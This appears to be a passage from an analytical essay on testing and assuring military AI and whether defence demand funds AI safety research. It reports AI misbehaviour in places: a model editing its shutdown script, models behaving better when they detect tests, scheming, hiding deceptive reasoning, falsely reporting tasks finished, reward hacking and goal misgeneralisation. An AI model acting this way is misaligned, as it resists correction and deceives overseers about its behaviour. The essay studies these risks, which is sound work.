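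Even with an error rate of 0.1 per cent, a weapon in wide use would attack the wrong thing an average of ten times in 10,000 engagements. The true rate may be much lower than this bound, or even zero, but 3,000 dives without an error can't show that.

Few programmes can run so many live trials. The test wing at Edwards Air Force Base in California flies a little over 1,900 test missions a year, according to the National Academies. At one trial per mission, 3,000 trials would occupy the whole wing for about a year and a half. The Patriot needed a far lower error rate than the munition, because friendly aircraft passed in front of its radars millions of times in 2003. The Army would have needed three million passes without an error to demonstrate an error rate below one in a million.

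### The multiplication of conditions

The calculation so far treats every dive as a sample of the same situation, but the munition might work well in sunshine and badly in fog. Suppose five factors affect it: terrain, weather, time of day, the enemy's camouflage and the strength of any jamming. If testers distinguish only four levels of each, there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 combinations. Showing an error rate below 1 per cent in each combination would take 307,200 clean dives.

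Designed experiments reduce the number of dives by choosing combinations carefully. With five factors at four levels each, a plan of 16 dives can cover every pairing of levels from two factors, such as fog with netting or dusk with heavy jamming. A plan of 64 dives can cover every combination of levels from three factors. If the munition always fails in fog when the launcher is under a net, the 16 dives will expose the fault. The manual recommends this approach, called combinatorial testing, along with fuzz testing, in which software feeds the system random and unexpected inputs.

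These methods are better at finding faults than at showing that faults are rare. Sixteen dives without an error support only the claim that the error rate is below 17 per cent, which is too weak to serve as a guarantee. The methods can also miss a failure that needs more than two conditions at once. At least five separate conditions contributed to the Tornado shootdown, and a test plan that covered every combination of three conditions might never have included all of them in one test.

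Simulation allows many more trials, since a computer can run thousands of dives overnight. The Pentagon often combines it with live testing, so that a real drone might search for simulated launchers while soldiers in simulators play the enemy. However many simulated dives succeed, the results may not carry over to the real world if the simulator is inaccurate, for example if its nets hang still and real ones move in the wind. The Department of Defense manual therefore requires testers to verify, validate and accredit their simulations, which includes comparing them with the real world, so some live trials are always necessary, at least to test the simulator.

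### What changes when a system learns

The National Academies committee thought the basic principles of systems engineering apply to AI as much as to aircraft. But several properties of learned systems weaken the evidence from tests.

Testers of ordinary software use the specification to choose test cases. If a program must sound an alarm above 300 knots, they try 299 and 301. A neural network has boundaries too, but nobody wrote them down, so testers do not know where to look. The manual defines emergent behaviour as unexpected patterns that nobody programmed. Neither the manual nor the directive gives testers much help in finding these patterns.

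Conditions in the field also differ from those on the test range. The committee considered it certain that AI models in service will encounter situations their training data did not cover and will behave in unanticipated ways. The manual suggests measuring how closely the test data resemble the expected battlefield. This is sensible, but a measurement made before a war depends on a guess about what the war will be like.

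Updates cause a different problem. Suppose the munition passes 3,000 dives and the Army then retrains its network on new pictures. The 3,000 dives are evidence about a network that the munition no longer carries. According to the manual, even retraining on the same pictures can produce a different model. Compressing a model to fit a smaller processor may also change its behaviour. Testers can rerun their stored images on the new network in minutes, but repeating the flights takes more time and money.

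The committee proposed making training, testing and retraining a continuous cycle, as makers of self-driving cars do. Their cars record difficult situations and send the data to developers, who use it to improve the model. Military units near the front often lack the bandwidth to send such data, and the committee knew of no commercial product that met the Air Force's needs. The wider test system has also been slow to change. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports GAO's finding that Pentagon policies for the programmes that account for most weapons spending largely lacked the practices of leading companies, such as involving testers early and testing in repeated cycles. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations.

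Finally, an enemy chooses conditions deliberately. If the munition errs in one dive in a thousand because a certain pattern of paint confuses it, an enemy who discovers the pattern will use it everywhere. The average error rate from the trials is then almost useless for predicting how the munition will perform in the next battle. The manual requires testers to attack the system themselves, by trying to deceive it or by tampering with the data it learns from. How much they learn depends on how inventive they are compared with the enemy.

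### Runtime assurance and the X-62A

Testers can't check everything a neural network might do, so engineers have looked for ways to make some of its mistakes harmless. One way is runtime assurance, in which a complex controller runs the system and a much simpler one is ready to take over. A Department of Defense (2025) guidebook on testing autonomous systems includes runtime assurance among its methods.

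A neural network might fly an aircraft with a backup controller ready to take over. The backup can perform only one manoeuvre, such as levelling the wings and climbing, and is simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly. A monitor checks many times a second whether the backup could still save the aircraft if it took over immediately. The monitor switches control to the backup just before it would be too late to recover.

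Suppose the network puts the aircraft into a dive at 200 metres per second, and the backup can slow the descent by 40 metres per second each second. Stopping the dive takes 200² / (2 × 40) = 500 metres. If the monitor and the switch need half a second to react, the aircraft loses another 100 metres. The monitor must therefore act while the aircraft is at least 600 metres above the lowest permitted height. As long as the instruments and controls work, the aircraft stays above that height whatever the network has learnt.

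The limits on time and area in the imagined munition are a basic version of the same safeguard. But no simple program can tell a rocket launcher from a lorry carrying pipes, which is why the Army needs the neural network. Runtime assurance also requires a safe action for the backup to take. An aircraft can usually climb, but a Patriot battery with a possible missile approaching has no safe option, because it may kill a friendly aircrew if it fires and its own crew may be killed if it does not.

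The X-62A, or VISTA, shows what this kind of protection makes possible. It is an F-16 that the Air Force modified so that experimental software can fly it. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious military research, used it in its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the programme's AI went from simulated dogfights to flying the real jet in less than three years, with the first flights in December 2022.

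The X-62A made 21 test flights by September 2023, and the AI eventually flew dogfights within visual range against a human-piloted F-16. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the team began with defensive manoeuvres and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reported that two pilots in the X-62A's cockpit could take control but never had to. Officials would not say how often the AI won. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, said its purpose was to show that the team could test such software safely.

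Besides its pilots, the aircraft has a "safety trip" system that works on a principle similar to runtime assurance. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory credits its design with speeding up the tests. The team can fly an AI agent, update it with data from the flight and fly the new version within hours, without raising new questions about the aircraft's safety.

The results support Hefron's claim about safe testing much better than any claim about the AI pilots. Even if each flight counts as one trial, 21 flights without a takeover support only a takeover rate below about 13 per cent. The evidence about any one agent is weaker still, because the flights tested several agents and the software kept changing between flights. The absence of takeovers also reflects the whole arrangement, including the limits around the AI, so it is weaker evidence of what the AI would do without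 those limits. Still, learning from unproven software in a fighter without losing the aircraft or its crew is an achievement, and other AI developers might copy the Air Force's approach.

### Proving what a small network will do

Formal verification replaces trials with mathematical proof. Engineers state a property that a neural network must have for every input within some range, and a program searches for a proof or a counterexample.

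Many neural networks consist of units that multiply each input by a weight, add up the results, and output zero if the total is negative. A small network might have two units and two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1. One unit computes x − y and the other computes y − x, with negative results becoming zero, and the network outputs the sum of the two results. An engineer wants to prove that this output never exceeds 1.5.

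A quick method adds the largest possible output of each unit. Each can reach 1, so this shows only that the total can't exceed 2, which is not good enough. The engineer then splits the problem into two cases. If x is at least as large as y, the second unit outputs zero and the first outputs at most 1. If y is larger, the first outputs zero and the second outputs at most 1. The total therefore never exceeds 1, and the proof covers infinitely many inputs, which no series of trials could do.

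Verifying a network is difficult because there are so many cases to check. Each unit can be on or off, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Verification programs can rule out most of these without examining each one, and researchers have proved useful properties of experimental collision-avoidance networks of about that size. Newer programs can handle larger networks, mostly for narrow questions such as whether a slight change to one image could alter its label, but they are nowhere near able to produce a complete proof about a model with billions of adjustable numbers.

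Besides size, another obstacle is that the engineer must state the property in mathematics. This is easy for "the aircraft never turns towards the intruder" when the inputs are distances and angles, but hard for "the munition attacks only rocket launchers" because there is no formula for which arrangements of pixels show a launcher.

### Assurance cases

A proof covers the munition's flight path and trials cover its camera, so somebody has to decide whether the two together show that the weapon is fit for use. An assurance case sets out the reasoning for that decision. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, quotes a Pentagon definition of it as "a structured argument", supported by evidence from testing, that a system is trustworthy enough to field in a specific range of contexts.

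For the munition, the main claim might be that it is acceptably unlikely to attack anything except enemy launchers during a forty-minute search of a particular kind of valley. The Army would divide this into smaller claims and attach evidence to each:

- The munition stays inside the valley and stops on time. Engineers have verified the program that enforces these limits and tested it in flight.
- The network rarely mistakes other objects for launchers. It made no errors in 3,000 trials across a planned range of conditions.
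- An operator can call off an attack. Testers have done so repeatedly while jamming the radio link.
- The Army will notice if the enemy changes its camouflage. Units send back images from each mission, and a named office compares them with the training data.

The case must then include a list of its assumptions and an explanation of why these claims are enough to establish the main one. A reviewer can challenge any part of it, whereas a test score alone would give her much less to examine. She might ask what happens if the munition follows a launcher into a village, or point out that all 3,000 trials used launchers of the same age and colour.

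One weakness of assurance cases is that people disagree about how much evidence is enough. Courtney, a US Navy officer, found that each service sets its own standards for sample sizes, statistical methods and attacks by a simulated enemy. If the Air Force certified a model that predicts faults in aircraft engines, and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, the Navy's testers would not even have to read the Air Force's case. An assurance case can also be persuasive without being sound, particularly when the people who write it want the weapon approved.

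### What the numbers assume

The 3/n calculation, on which the munition's case relies, is valid only if the trials are a fair sample of how the Army will use the weapon. Three hundred dives on one sunny afternoon share the same light and weather, so they provide much less evidence than 300 independent trials. If the launchers on a test range always stand on concrete pads, the network may have learnt to look for the concrete. It would then pass every trial but fail where there was no concrete, and testers could not tell from the results. They can reduce this risk by varying the conditions and keeping their independent data secret.

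The calculation also assumes that the system does not change its behaviour when it is being tested. Engineers rarely had to think about this with older weapons, because a radar or a fuse cannot recognise a test. Some advanced AI models can, and if such a model behaves better when it detects a test, 3,000 trials without a failure put an upper limit on its failure rate in tests but not in real use.

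## The case that defence demand pays for AI safety

Testers who can't tell whether a model has detected a test have good reason to want research on what happens inside it. The White House made a similar argument in *America's AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025 (House Science Committee, 2026). The plan is mostly about winning a technological race, but one passage, quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), connects AI safety research to defence. The passage says that engineers know in general how large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) work, but often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. This makes it hard to predict what any one system will do, and an unpredictable system is hard to use in defence or other work "where lives are at stake".

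The White House therefore proposed investment in interpretability, control and robustness. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's outputs from the calculations inside it, while control research tries to keep a model within limits even if its aims are wrong. According to the encyclopaedia article *AI Action Plan*, DARPA was to start a programme with two civilian bodies, the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Breaking Defense adds that the Pentagon was to work with several civilian departments to organise "AI hackathons" open to outside experts.

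The White House plan supports the view that military demand is good for AI safety. The White House wanted AI that it could use in war, and it called for much the same research as people who worry about misalignment. But this is still only a plan, and according to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, about a third of the plan's recommended actions had no lead agency, none had a timetable, and it was unclear whether any new money would follow.

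Judd Rosenblatt (2025), who runs the software company AE Studio, added competition with China to the case in his Wall Street Journal article *AI Is Learning to Escape Human Control*. He defines alignment as the science of making AI systems do "what we intend them to do", and he points out that Chinese military doctrine treats controllable AI as strategically essential. This implies that a country that neglects alignment gives its rival a military advantage.

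Rosenblatt cites a test by Palisade Research, a non-profit laboratory, as evidence that control is still an unsolved problem. In 79 of 100 trials, an OpenAI model edited a script that would have shut it down. The Chinese defence specialists whom Sam Bresnick read doubted whether commanders could trust AI in combat, which is some evidence that solving the problem would help a country win wars.

The strongest version of the argument is in *Off Target* (2026), a working paper by Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Off Target* starts from the restrictions that agencies already put on AI. A model that analyses intelligence has access to only some of the data, and a model that helps with hacking has to run in a sealed-off environment. These restrictions limit the models' usefulness more as the models improve, because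 a model skilled at hacking is most useful on the open internet and one skilled at planning is most useful when connected to the command system. Eventually, the main obstacle is a lack of enough trust in the models to lift the restrictions. When that happens, the paper argues, "the decisive edge" will go to the country whose armed forces can depend on the AI they field.

The three men distinguish misalignment from ordinary unreliability. Better engineering will improve a targeting system that is bad at recognising targets, but if the system has learnt to look for the wrong targets, the same engineering may only make it better at finding them. They also think national security agencies may be the first to face a model that could copy itself to computers outside its operators' control, because these agencies are the most likely to use models with advanced hacking skills. If so, a government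 would have a selfish reason to pay for research on even catastrophic misalignment.

AI companies also have commercial reasons to align their models, but CNAS expects them to spend too little on it, because they compete on visible measures of performance and outsiders can hardly judge the quality of their alignment work. The argument depends on companies spending too little, because defence money adds nothing to safety if it pays for research they would have done anyway.

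### Are unsafe weapons ineffective?

A simpler argument is that unsafe weapons are ineffective, so armed forces will avoid them out of self-interest. Three prominent American writers on military technology have made similar arguments, but their positions differ.

Paul Scharre, who wrote *Army of None*, comes closest to making this case. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), he argues that armed forces will need rules for AI because they "will want to ensure their weapons function as intended on the battlefield". He considers the loss of trust in the Patriot missile system in 2003 even more damaging than the shootdowns that caused it. He also describes AI "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its user, as a new kind of insider threat that militaries will need new methods to detect. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and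 its Applications* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Dong and colleagues, one of whom works at the US Army War College, likewise count poor reliability in unfamiliar surroundings as a threat to military effectiveness.

Yet Scharre blames the Pentagon's slow adoption of AI today on bureaucracy, slow procurement and a military culture that resists change, not on safety policies or ethical worries. If he is right, a defence secretary who wants more AI in service next year should reform procurement before paying for alignment research. CNAS's prediction that trust will become the main obstacle may still come true.

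Scharre's essay also describes two computer worms that provide a good test of the simple argument. Stuxnet, which attacked Iranian centrifuges, had several built-in safeguards. By Scharre's account it reached computers in 150 countries but did no damage outside its target. NotPetya, which Russia released against Ukraine in 2017, had no such safeguards and did $10 billion of damage around the world. That did not make it useless to Russia, because much of the damage was in other countries, and an unsafe weapon is bad for its owner only when the owner suffers the consequences.

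In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz (2026) acknowledges that militaries are often conservative about new capabilities, but he expects them to misjudge how well a technology works. Early on, there is often a period of hype in which users believe it works better than it does. Later, there may be a "trust gap", in which it works better than they believe. This is a problem for the view that military demand pays for safety, because commanders have the least interest in assurance during the hype, when they need it most.

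Horowitz does give one example of restraint. He told ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that Anthropic was probably right about the limits of language models in autonomous weapons, and that these limits were also why the Pentagon was not using them that way. But not using a technology costs less than making it reliable. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve its models' reliability, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

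Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, is the least optimistic of the three. In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), he recognises why the American military seeks technological superiority but warns that "superiority is not synonymous with security". He expects complex and opaque new technologies to lead to accidents, unplanned effects and sabotage. That gives armed forces a self-interested reason to care about safety, but Danzig's warning implies that they can't be relied on to reject unsafe weapons. He also doubts the usual remedy of having a person approve each attack, arguing in Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018) that it is probably too late by the time a decision reaches the operator. If so, money for safety does more good at the design stage, where alignment researchers also work.

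### One purchase, two benefits

Economists call something a public good if everybody can benefit from it at once and nobody can stop others from using it. A published method for preventing misalignment would be a public good. Every country would gain from it no matter who paid, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay.

Cornes and Sandler (1984), in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*, studied purchases that produce a public good and a private benefit together. In their model, a buyer pays a price p for each unit of some commodity. Each unit yields a fixed amount β of the private benefit and a fixed amount γ of the public one. The buyer goes on buying until

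p = β × (value to the buyer of one more unit of the private benefit) + γ × (value to the buyer of one more unit of the public benefit)

The equation leaves out what the public benefit is worth to everyone else, which is why buyers usually provide too little of it. But a large enough private benefit can keep a buyer spending even if the buyer gains very little from the public benefit.

Cornes and Sandler applied the model to NATO. Nuclear deterrence protected all the allies at once, so each could leave much of the cost to the others. Conventional forces are harder to share, because a division guarding one border cannot also guard another. Under the doctrine of "flexible response", which they date to 1973, NATO expected a war in Europe to begin with conventional fighting, so the European allies needed their own forces as well as the shared deterrent. Under the model, this would make them less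 inclined to cut their spending when others spent more. Sandler and the economist Murdoch found strong support for this in a separate study of nine allies.

Research on dependable AI could work the same way. The private benefit would be a more usable military, and the public benefit would be a safety spillover, meaning knowledge or tools that also lower the risk of misalignment for everyone.

Suppose a $100 million project would find a way to tell, from a model's internal calculations, whether the model has recognised that it is being tested. The lower risk of misalignment would be worth $300 million to the world, but the state that paid for the project would receive only $30 million of that benefit. A government that counts only its own benefits would therefore not fund it.

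But the same discovery would let the army trust its test results and field a system that it would otherwise have to leave in storage. Suppose this is worth $80 million to the state. The state's total benefit is now $80 million + $30 million = $110 million, which is more than the cost, so it funds the project. The rest of the world gets $270 million worth of safety without paying anything.

These numbers are imaginary, and nobody knows how to value a slightly lower risk of catastrophe. But the example shows why a state need not be altruistic to fund the project. The military benefit makes the project worth funding even if the state receives only a tenth of the worldwide gain in safety, whereas without that benefit it would need more than a third.

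The result also depends on how large officials believe the military benefit is. During one of Horowitz's periods of hype, they might think their test results were already trustworthy and value the discovery at $20 million instead of $80 million. Their total would then be $50 million, and they would turn the project down.

### The project with the smaller spillover

In Cornes and Sandler's model, every unit of the commodity produces the same mix of private and public benefits. A defence ministry can usually choose between research projects with different mixes, so the model needs an extension.

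Suppose the ministry can afford only one of two $100 million projects. Project A would build a tool that checks whether one type of drone still recognises its targets when the enemy changes camouflage. Project B would develop a general method for finding out what aims a large model has learnt. The state again keeps a tenth of the safety benefit.

| Value in millions of dollars | Project A | Project B |
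|---|---|---|
| Military value to the paying state | 120 | 90 |
| Safety value to the whole world | 30 | 270 |
| The paying state's share of the safety value | 3 | 27 |
| Total for the paying state | 123 | 117 |
| Total for the world, including the paying state | 150 | 360 |

The state chooses the drone tool, which is worth 123 to it, over the general method, which is worth 117. The world would gain far more from the general method, 360 compared with 150. Those totals count the state's military value as a gain for the world, which its rivals would dispute, but the gain in safety alone is 270 from the general method and 30 from the drone tool.

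The officials' choice in this example follows from their priorities. They count military value in full and the world's safety at a tenth, so a gain of 30 in military value outweighs a gain of 240 in safety, which they count as only 24. Self-interest is enough to get some research funded, but it doesn't direct the money to the research with the largest spillover.

Secrecy can cause a similar loss. Suppose the ministry could classify the results of the first project, which detects whether a model has recognised a test, and still keep its own $30 million worth of safety. Its total would remain $110 million, so it would lose nothing by withholding the other $270 million worth from everyone else.

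How often the best military project differs from the best safety project is an empirical question. CNAS gives one reason to expect differences. Companies have usually tried to make their models helpful, honest and harmless, whereas national security work may require a model to keep secrets, deceive an enemy or help to kill people. The army would need a model that does these things only with authorisation, and a hospital would have little use for research on how to train one. But researchers might learn a good deal about preventing deception altogether from a method that reliably confined it to authorised cases.

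### Money and conditions that could tip the choice

People who favour defence funding can reasonably reply that the state in the example prefers the drone tool by only $6 million. A $7 million grant for the general method alone would make the method worth $124 million to the state, against $123 million for the tool.

Other countries would have good reason to offer it, because they would gain $216 million more from the general method ($243 million) than from the drone tool ($27 million). They might still wait for one another to pay, as NATO's members once did, but the bill would be much smaller.

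A government can also use its own research agencies. CNAS recommends that the National Science Foundation, DARPA and IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research funder, look for promising alignment work that companies neglect. This means giving some officials a budget and a purpose broader than developing weapons.

The government could also attach conditions to what it buys. The Federation of American Scientists wants federal agencies to favour interpretable AI in their purchases, especially for high-stakes uses, and to sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups. Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, reads the memorandum NSPM-11 as already making assurance a term of the contract and treating speed and safeguards as joint requirements. Horowitz, writing alongside him in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets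 Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, sees a gap between the memorandum's words and what people believe the administration will do.

In the example, conditions on funding work as long as complying with them is cheap. If Congress let the ministry fund only methods that also work outside weapons, the drone tool would be ineligible, and the ministry would choose the general method, which is worth $117 million to it and costs $100 million. But if complying with the rule added more than $17 million to the cost, the ministry would fund neither project.

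A badly chosen purchasing condition could make models more dangerous. Many advanced models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text sometimes reveals plans to deceive the user. CNAS warns that if a government refused to buy any model whose reasoning contained such plans, a developer could meet the condition by training the model to stop writing them down. That might leave the deception in place and remove the best chance of noticing it. The paper recommends that agencies instead run exercises in which a red team, a group of experts playing the adversary, tries to get past the safeguards with the access a misaligned model would have.

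## The case that an obedient weapon is not an aligned AI

The argument that defence money pays for safety assumes that armed forces and safety researchers want roughly the same thing from an AI system. People who consider military demand irrelevant to safety reject that assumption. They think armed forces could field a system that meets every military requirement and still has the wrong aims.

In the White House memorandum NSPM-11, reliability is always relative to a requirement and given conditions, so someone must have specified both. Misalignment concerns what the system pursues, which matters most in situations that the specifications don't cover.

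Suppose an army trains a model to plan supply convoys and requires it to meet 95 per cent of ammunition requests within twelve hours. Two versions of the model pass every test with the same score. Training has given one the aim of supplying units as their commanders wish, and the other the aim of getting ammunition to the front. Then the two sides agree to a ceasefire that forbids moving ammunition within ten kilometres of the line. The requirement does not mention ceasefires. The version that follows commanders' wishes stops the convoys, while the other sends them along farm tracks that avoid the checkpoints. Both versions were equally reliable, and the army could not have distinguished them by their test scores.

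The robustness that NSPM-11 also demands could make this failure worse, because a planner that handles unfamiliar roads well will get more ammunition past the checkpoints. CNAS made a similar point about targeting systems, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes one about an AI that predicts the results of its possible actions but scores them wrongly.

### The coin at the end of the level

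Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an AI keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The AI learnt by trial and error and was rewarded only for reaching the coin. It trained on many different computer-generated levels so that it could not memorise a route, but in all of them the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

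The researchers then put the coin in random places. The AI generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

The agent's skills still worked because the enemies and obstacles were of the same kinds as before, and a jump that clears an obstacle works wherever the coin is. The intended goal did not carry over because "reach the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward on every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

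In the air force example, officials chose a bad score when they rewarded a model for reporting aircraft as ready to fly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls this goal misspecification. A military can reduce it by writing better requirements, but that would not have helped in CoinRun, where the reward was correct.

To find out more precisely what the AI was pursuing, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The AI reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so its goal was to go right, not to reach the wall. Yet the part of the system that estimates how promising a situation is gave its highest ratings just before the wall, so an engineer who inspected only those ratings would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

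They also proposed a way to distinguish a wrong goal from a breakdown. It compares how likely a system's path would be if the system were pursuing a goal with how likely it would be if the system were following a rule without one. In a small grid world, the method gave a 99.99 per cent probability that an agent was goal-directed if it reliably went to where its target used to be, and about 7 per cent for an agent that got stuck. Such a measure would be very useful to a military tester, but the researchers acknowledge that it quickly becomes impossible to compute as environments grow larger and more complex.

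An ordinary test score can hide the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment with 100,000 training levels. The trained AI got the coin in 59 per cent of the test levels, but a comparison agent that ignored the coin got it in 55.5 per cent. The small difference may only mean that the trained AI was better at staying alive.

Military testers could reasonably propose more varied training, which can help. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels, the AI went for the coin much more often. But the original levels already varied a great deal in other ways, and somebody had to realise that the coin's position mattered. A little variety may not be enough, either. When the researchers varied the position of a piece of cheese within one corner of a maze, the AI trained to find it kept using location as a guide until that region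 was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports promising results from training an AI on the situations where it falls furthest short of the best possible result, but this does not yet prevent the problem in all cases.

The line between unreliability and misalignment is not sharp. A munition that had learnt to look for concrete pads instead of rocket launchers would fly well but attack the wrong thing, and military testers already look for faults of that kind. Goal misgeneralisation is more worrying than a breakdown because a system that keeps its skills can do harm with them. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows this with an AI that had learnt to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. The AI got stuck when the researchers turned its view upside down. When they instead replaced the expert with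 a bot that took the wrong order, the AI followed it skilfully and collected repeated penalties, scoring worse than if it had done nothing.

### The same failure in language models

Researchers have since found similar behaviour in language models, although the clearest examples are mild or artificial. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten example conversations in which it asked for the values of two unknowns before calculating an answer. They then asked it for 6 + 2, which contains no unknowns, and it replied, "What's 6?" It could still do the arithmetic, but it had picked up the habit of asking at least one question before answering. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a case closer to CoinRun. The right answer to every multiple-choice question in training was A, and the model learnt to pick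 that position rather than the correct answer.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes a more striking failure. The researchers first trained a small language model to answer as one of two characters, Alice or Bob, about equally often. Alice answered questions marked A correctly and refused questions marked B, while Bob did the opposite. The researchers then rewarded the model for correct answers to questions marked A, which led it to answer as Alice and therefore to refuse questions marked B. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on questions marked A but fell from 40 per cent to zero on questions marked B, even though the questions were identical apart from the label.

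Another of their experiments labelled tasks by year. After training on 2025 tasks, the model still underperformed on those from 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 tasks did not improve its performance on 2027 tasks. An army that retrained a system after each failure could similarly find that every repair appeared to work until conditions changed again. However, Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built these behaviours into the model and warn that natural failures may look quite different. Their results show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are.

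Less contrived evidence comes from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises studies in which language models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as harmful advice, became misaligned much more broadly. This matters to armed forces because they adapt commercial models. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports early deployments of advanced models tuned for the military. Military tuning might not have the same effect, but if it did, a test confined to the military task would probably miss it. The test would be weaker still if the model could recognise that it was being tested, as some models can.

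### Whose intentions count?

Even if researchers solved these problems and could give a model exactly the aims they intended, somebody would still have to choose those aims. NSPM-11's definition of steerability refers only to "a given set of objectives", and Nguyen, the former National Security Agency official, reads this as "steerable to the commander's intent". A perfectly steerable system would serve a reckless or criminal commander just as well as a careful one.

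A general might order his planning system to find the journalists who reported on a failed operation and list them as enemy agents. Human staff might refuse, delay or tell somebody outside the command, but a system with no aims except the general's would produce the list in minutes.

The White House sets legal limits. AI systems must operate within the law, the accountability pillar forbids unauthorised or unlawful surveillance, and the memorandum's definition of the chain of command includes the phrase "a lawful objective". But officials have to apply these limits, and the definition of steerability does not include them. Nguyen points out that nobody has settled whether the AI company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what is lawful. He thinks Congress should. Horowitz warns in the same publication that human accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect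 institutional checks. The privacy group EPIC writes more harshly in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Lawfare considers contracts structurally insufficient for governing autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, so they are not a good substitute for law.

Strictly speaking, a system that obeys a reckless general is not misaligned. It has the aims its operator intended, and the harm comes from the operator. The general's list is therefore a different kind of objection from CoinRun. Military research could still prevent misalignment, but that would not be enough to make powerful AI safe.

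The usual definition of misalignment also doesn't clearly settle whether a model is misaligned when its developer and operator want different things, as Anthropic and the Pentagon did over the use of Anthropic's models. If a developer trains a model to refuse to choose targets without human approval, and a commander orders it to choose them, its refusal matches the developer's intentions but not the commander's.

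The Pentagon already specifies some general behaviour in its contracts. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes new guidance requiring language models to prioritise factual accuracy, acknowledge uncertainty and avoid slanting their answers towards an ideology. Suppliers have 15 business days to respond to a written notice of an apparent violation. A model that admits uncertainty would also be useful to safety researchers, so this requirement brings military purchasing closer to alignment than a target for speed or accuracy would. But the contracts also give officials a large role in deciding what counts as an ideological slant.

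### Who can correct a fielded model?

Whose intentions count becomes a practical question when a model needs repair. Under NSPM-11, agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule covers the "capability" to do these things, so a supplier's promise not to do them may not be enough. Agencies could comply by running the model on government computers that the supplier cannot reach. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* describes the rule as the memo's most striking provision, because a company could no longer decide on its own to withdraw a deployed model from military use.

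The military reason for requiring developers to ask before they update a model is that no army wants its air defences to depend on a supplier's goodwill or the security of its computers. The rule could also make systems safer, because testers who had examined the old version could repeat their work on the new one before soldiers use it.

But the rule could delay an urgent correction. Suppose a developer discovers that its model sometimes reports tasks as finished when it has abandoned them. The developer can correct the public version the same day. For the military version, it must first convince officials that the fault is serious, and they will probably want to test the correction. If the corrected model is slower at something commanders value, they may keep the faulty one. If the model runs on a classified network, the developer may not be able to see how often the fault occurs there.

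The government may not be able to make corrections itself. Nguyen describes it as a customer for technology that it did not design and cannot replicate, and it may also lack the legal right to modify the model. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) explains that the Pentagon needs AI systems that it can have modified and upgraded, and calls its strategy for acquiring the necessary intellectual property rights "conflicted". In the worst case, only the developer would know how to repair the model, and it would need permission that the government had not given.

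The penalties could discourage developers from withdrawing faulty models. NSPM-11 tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, as far as the law permits, with exceptions of up to a year. A developer that had withdrawn two models might hesitate to withdraw a third. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's four pillars to become contract requirements. The effect of those requirements will depend on their wording. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government procurement at George Washington University, said in Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026), "I'm waiting to see what that looks like in a clause."

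A good clause could approve some emergency corrections in advance. The two sides might agree on a list of serious faults that would allow the developer to replace the model within hours, while the unit went back to an older system. The General Services Administration, which makes purchases for much of the federal government, offers another approach. Its clause for language models, in effect since 19 October 2026, covers notices of changes to a model, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). Developers can act faster if they only have to give notice than if they must wait for approval. Suppliers must also provide reasonable means for human oversight and intervention, as MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports.

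### What obedience contributes

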